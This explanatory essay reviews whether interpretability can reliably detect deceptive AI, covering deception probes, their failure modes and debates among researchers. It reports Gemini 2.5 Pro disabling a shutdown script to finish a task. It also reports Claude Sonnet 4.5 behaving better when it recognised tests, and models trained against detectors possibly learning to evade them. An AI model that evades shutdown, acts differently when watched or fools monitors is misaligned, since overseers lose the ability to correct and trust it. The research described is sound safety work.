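People who want to use interpretability on advanced AI systems hope that examining a system's internals will let researchers tell why it acts as it does and whether it will act the same way in untested situations. Few of them expect a proof, but this weaker understanding would still be valuable. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) describes the difficulty as knowing whether a model's decisions reflect sound reasoning, accidental correlations or misaligned goals.

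In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that talking to a model isn't enough to find these problems, because a deceptive model can give reassuring answers. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming this reliable within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

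Explaining an answer a model has already given is easier than predicting its answer to an unfamiliar input. For an explanation, a researcher can look for the components that produced the answer, but a prediction also requires knowing what rule each component follows, where that rule fails, and which other components determine the answer when it fails.

### Why one good explanation may not be enough

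Suppose a model declines to help people make poisons, and three of its attention heads contribute to the refusal. One responds to the names of toxic chemicals, another to requests for step-by-step instructions, and the third to signs that the user wants to hurt someone. On the developer's test prompts, all three push the model towards refusing. A researcher who finds the head for chemical names can show by ablation that it contributes to the refusals, and can correctly explain why it responded to each prompt.

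This explanation helps little if a user refers to the chemicals by code names, because the head then contributes nothing and the other two determine whether the model refuses. The head might also make the model refuse a parent who asks which cleaning products are poisonous.

For example, the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small looked alike until researchers repeated both names in the sentence, when one head no longer distinguished between the names.

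Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a similar problem with a neuron in BERT. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated it most, but in a different collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. A developer's tests also use just one collection of text, so a pattern found in them may not hold for the different text that users supply.

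Explanations may not carry over to other models either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), discusses the assumption that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If this were false, they write, attempts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because each network could have its own procedure for the same task. The evidence is mixed. Networks that learn modular addition may use either the Clock or the Pizza method, while Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B rely on the same general kinds of arithmetic rules.

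### Detectors that respond to the wrong thing

Developers who want to monitor a model in use need a method that takes less work than a full explanation. One option is a linear probe, like those that read the Othello board from a model's activations. To build a deception detector, researchers can collect activations while a model follows instructions to be honest or to deceive, then train a probe to tell the two apart.

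Researchers often report the probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recounts excellent early results from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that such probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that was absent from the training data. But Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2026 that the average score on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261, after four models received further training with automatically checkable rewards. That training had never rewarded the models for fooling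 the probe.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that a probe score below 0.5 doesn't show that a model has stopped representing the truth unless the probe was measuring truth to begin with. In an invented example, a system message sets an access flag to 1 or 0, and further instructions specify what the model should report.

| Instructions | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flag | 1 | 1 |
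| Report the flag | 0 | 0 |
| Report the opposite | 1 | 0 |
| Report the opposite | 0 | 1 |

If researchers train a probe only on cases where the model should report the flag, the labels for the truth and for the prescribed answer are identical. Training a probe to recognise the truth then produces exactly the same probe as training one to recognise the prescribed answer. When the instructions ask for the opposite, every label flips, so

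AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

A probe that scores 0.08 at recognising the truth in those cases scores 0.92 at recognising the prescribed answer.

The paper reports a case in which the usual test missed a large difference between two probes. For one variant of a prompt, the researchers compared a probe retrained for that variant with one left unchanged. Both were perfect on the usual test, which uses new examples in which the model complied with its instructions. On trials that set the truth against a rival answer, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. The unchanged probe's high score shows that the activations still contained information about the truth.

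Mixed components could make such mistakes more likely. If some components add information about the truth to the residual stream and others add information about the instructions, training a probe can't separate the two kinds of information unless the data include cases where the truth and the instructions conflict.

Deception may also be too varied for a single detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Their experiments with synthetic data suggested that this gain is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance. They advise organisations to define the threats that concern them and choose probes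 to match, but this leaves out any form of deception that nobody anticipated.

The term "deception probe" can be misleading, because some probes that their developers call by that name are effectively lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters who deny established facts. Such a model makes false statements without necessarily trying to mislead the user. The probes differ mainly in their training data, and a probe trained on plain factual statements can struggle in ordinary chats.

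Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, is more optimistic. Deception probes with standard training failed when the style of the text changed, but training on a range of styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in the training data. This worked in models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. Kumar concludes that the weakness came from narrow training data, not a basic limit of the method.

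More varied data will help only if it adds the kind of variation that was missing. In the access-flag example, rewriting the instructions in a hundred styles would not help if the prescribed answer were still always true. Similarly, additional training examples corrected BERT's errors on HANS but not on a kind of passive sentence that the researchers had left out.

### Can anyone fully understand a messy network?

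Hendrycks and Hiscott think the difficulty extends beyond any one method. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so a paragraph explaining the model would have to be roughly a billion times smaller. If such an explanation existed, they argue, the model could probably be much simpler. A summary could preserve the main patterns but would lose the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

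This argument fits a model that has a separate rule for each small set of problems. It is weaker where many components share a rule, as in the modular-addition network whose 512 neurons all fit one formula. It also applies mainly to short explanations of a whole model, whereas Amodei's scan would look for particular flaws.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record, describing the returns on interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model. The study found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. Potts (2025) disagrees in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writing that the number of success stories is rising fast.

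As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They argue that individual parts reveal little, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. But self-repair could hide the effect of removing layers that matter in the normal model. Probes also rely on patterns across many neurons, and they can still respond to the wrong thing.

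Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, accepts some of the criticism but still considers the field worth investing in. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies interpretability, used to believe it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks this argument applies a stricter standard to other methods than to interpretability. A model can fake its answers, but researchers examining its internals can also miss important features or misinterpret the ones they find.

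In his description, models seem to have some clean structure along with a "long tail" of odd heuristics and special cases, which fits the component studies well. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure. He also thinks it is much easier to find evidence of deception than to show that there is none.

In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of the small parts they address. Nanda doubted that even 99.9% would be enough, because the understood part could contain a very long tail of heuristics. He didn't know what might emerge from combining many things that each make sense. The bracket errors in GPT-2 XL are a small example,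 because they seem to depend on the sum of many simple contributions.

Later in 2025, his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger safety goal. It changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had expected probes built from autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

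The team focuses on the clearer structure and is willing to ignore the messy heuristics or only limit their effects. This approach is reasonable if dangerous behaviour comes from the clearer structure, but the evidence on other behaviours is mixed. A few attention heads in late layers accounted for much of the shortcut that researchers planted in GPT-2, whereas arithmetic in Llama3-8B depends on about 200 neurons in each later layer.

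A member of OpenAI's interpretability team defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The main argument is that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. The author compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears.

The essay also disputes that progress has stalled. The name circuit in GPT-2 Small contains more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, whereas in weight-sparse models about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The author concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, but sees this as a reason to keep improving the methods and value rigour more highly.

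One reader replied that a person can't hold all the detail of an advanced system in mind. Answering even one question about it perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. Less rigorous arguments might be enough, but the reader thought that self-repair and negative heads made such arguments hard in practice too.

Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find explanations for many small ranges of inputs but none that covers them all. The bracket study suggests they might, since the circuits it found varied greatly with the depth of nesting. Local explanations could still be useful, but somebody would have to work out which one applies to each new input.

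Supporters of full understanding object to the pragmatic approach because if developers train a model until a detector stops raising alarms, the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to deceive. Understanding the cause of the deception might let developers correct it directly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging methods by measured results favours whatever beats a simple baseline, even if it produces little understanding.

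Amodei accepts that the work is far from complete. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He argues that partial success is useful, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. Nanda would probably agree, but he doubts that these gains will ever produce high reliability without a major breakthrough.

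For now, the component studies support Nanda's caution about reliability. They don't rule out full understanding, because better units or sparser models may still reveal simpler rules.

### How developers have used interpretability

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how an incomplete understanding of a model can be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When the team subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

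This is good evidence that the 0% score was misleading, but 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave outside tests. Subtracting the direction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. If the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour, and the true rate could be lower. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. One way is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much.

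The method didn't require explaining any individual component. Adding or subtracting a direction changes the residual stream as a whole, so the case supports the kind of approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend more than it supports reverse-engineering circuits. Sparse autoencoders did not outperform this simpler method.

Amodei describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others looked for it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Nanda's team cautions that the researchers looking for the flaw had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a flaw that arose on its own.

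Sometimes developers don't need to examine a model's internals. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

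Newer tools use a language model to describe activations in words, to try to make internals as easy to read as written reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such a tool can report reasoning that never took place, and that researchers can't trace the description back to a particular part of the activation. Researchers should therefore test a fluent description as they would any other explanation, including by using it to predict what will happen when they change the activation.

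Nanda makes only modest claims for the simpler tools. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes" because they are simple and work, but he wants them used alongside other methods. In the discussion of his essay, he said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

### How far the evidence reaches

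Most studies of individual components use open models with up to about 70 billion weights, on narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check. Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla, a closed model of about the same size, and the work on line breaks and addition used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial but fairly old model. There seems to be no comparable study that scores individual components in the most capable models of 2026, so the claim that those models contain similar mixtures of rules is an extrapolation.

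Components in advanced AI systems plausibly also rely on different and sometimes faulty rules, because training strengthens rules that help on average in models of any size. But the bracket and arithmetic studies tested answers that models gave immediately. Advanced systems often write out their reasoning first and sometimes notice their own mistakes, so a faulty rule may matter less. Nanda's team is also wary of drawing conclusions from models as small as GPT-2 Small, whose quirks may not generalise to advanced ones.

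Explanations may also become outdated if a system keeps learning after its release. Nanda wasn't very worried about this when a reader raised it. He expects interpretations to break only if the additional training uses a sizeable fraction of the original compute, and researchers could then repeat their analysis. The bracket head L30H0 is a reason for some caution, because its rule worked on more prompts after further training on code.

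### Which uses survive

Mixed components do little to hinder the search for faults. If researchers find an input on which one component causes the model to fail, the fault is real even if they haven't examined the other components. An incomplete explanation can also help them decide where to look. For example, the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku led researchers to insert "@@" into ordinary prose. A test based on a wrong explanation will probably find nothing, but researchers lose little by running it.

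Targeted repairs can work, though they need testing for effects on the model's other abilities. Strengthening a few attention heads corrected bracket errors in several models, but it didn't establish which components had caused the errors.

Probes can still be useful as a first check on a model's responses. Suppose that 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of these and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 deceptive responses and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses are deceptive. But a check that takes more compute, such as having another model read the written reasoning, is then needed for only about 1% of all responses. The ten deceptive responses that the probe missed are not checked again.

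Running two monitors on every response can catch more problems than running one, but as with voting among rules, this helps little if both fail on the same inputs. A probe is most useful alongside methods that fail on different inputs, which is why Nanda recommends combining it with methods that examine a model's outputs.

Certifying that a model has no dangerous fault is much harder. Suppose an explanation accounts for 99.9% of a model's performance on a test, and the model misbehaves on one input in 10,000. If the explanation left out the components that cause the misbehaviour, its score might fall by only 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.1-point gap that researchers already accept. A high score therefore can't rule out a rare fault. Neither can a circuit that passes its tests, because very different circuits may pass the same tests. Useful proofs exist only for small networks and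 single layers.

Developers can still give narrower assurances. They could report, for example, that a deception probe worked on a stated set of prompts where the truth and the prescribed answer conflict. If they retrain the probe, change the prompt format or train the model further, they need to repeat the test.
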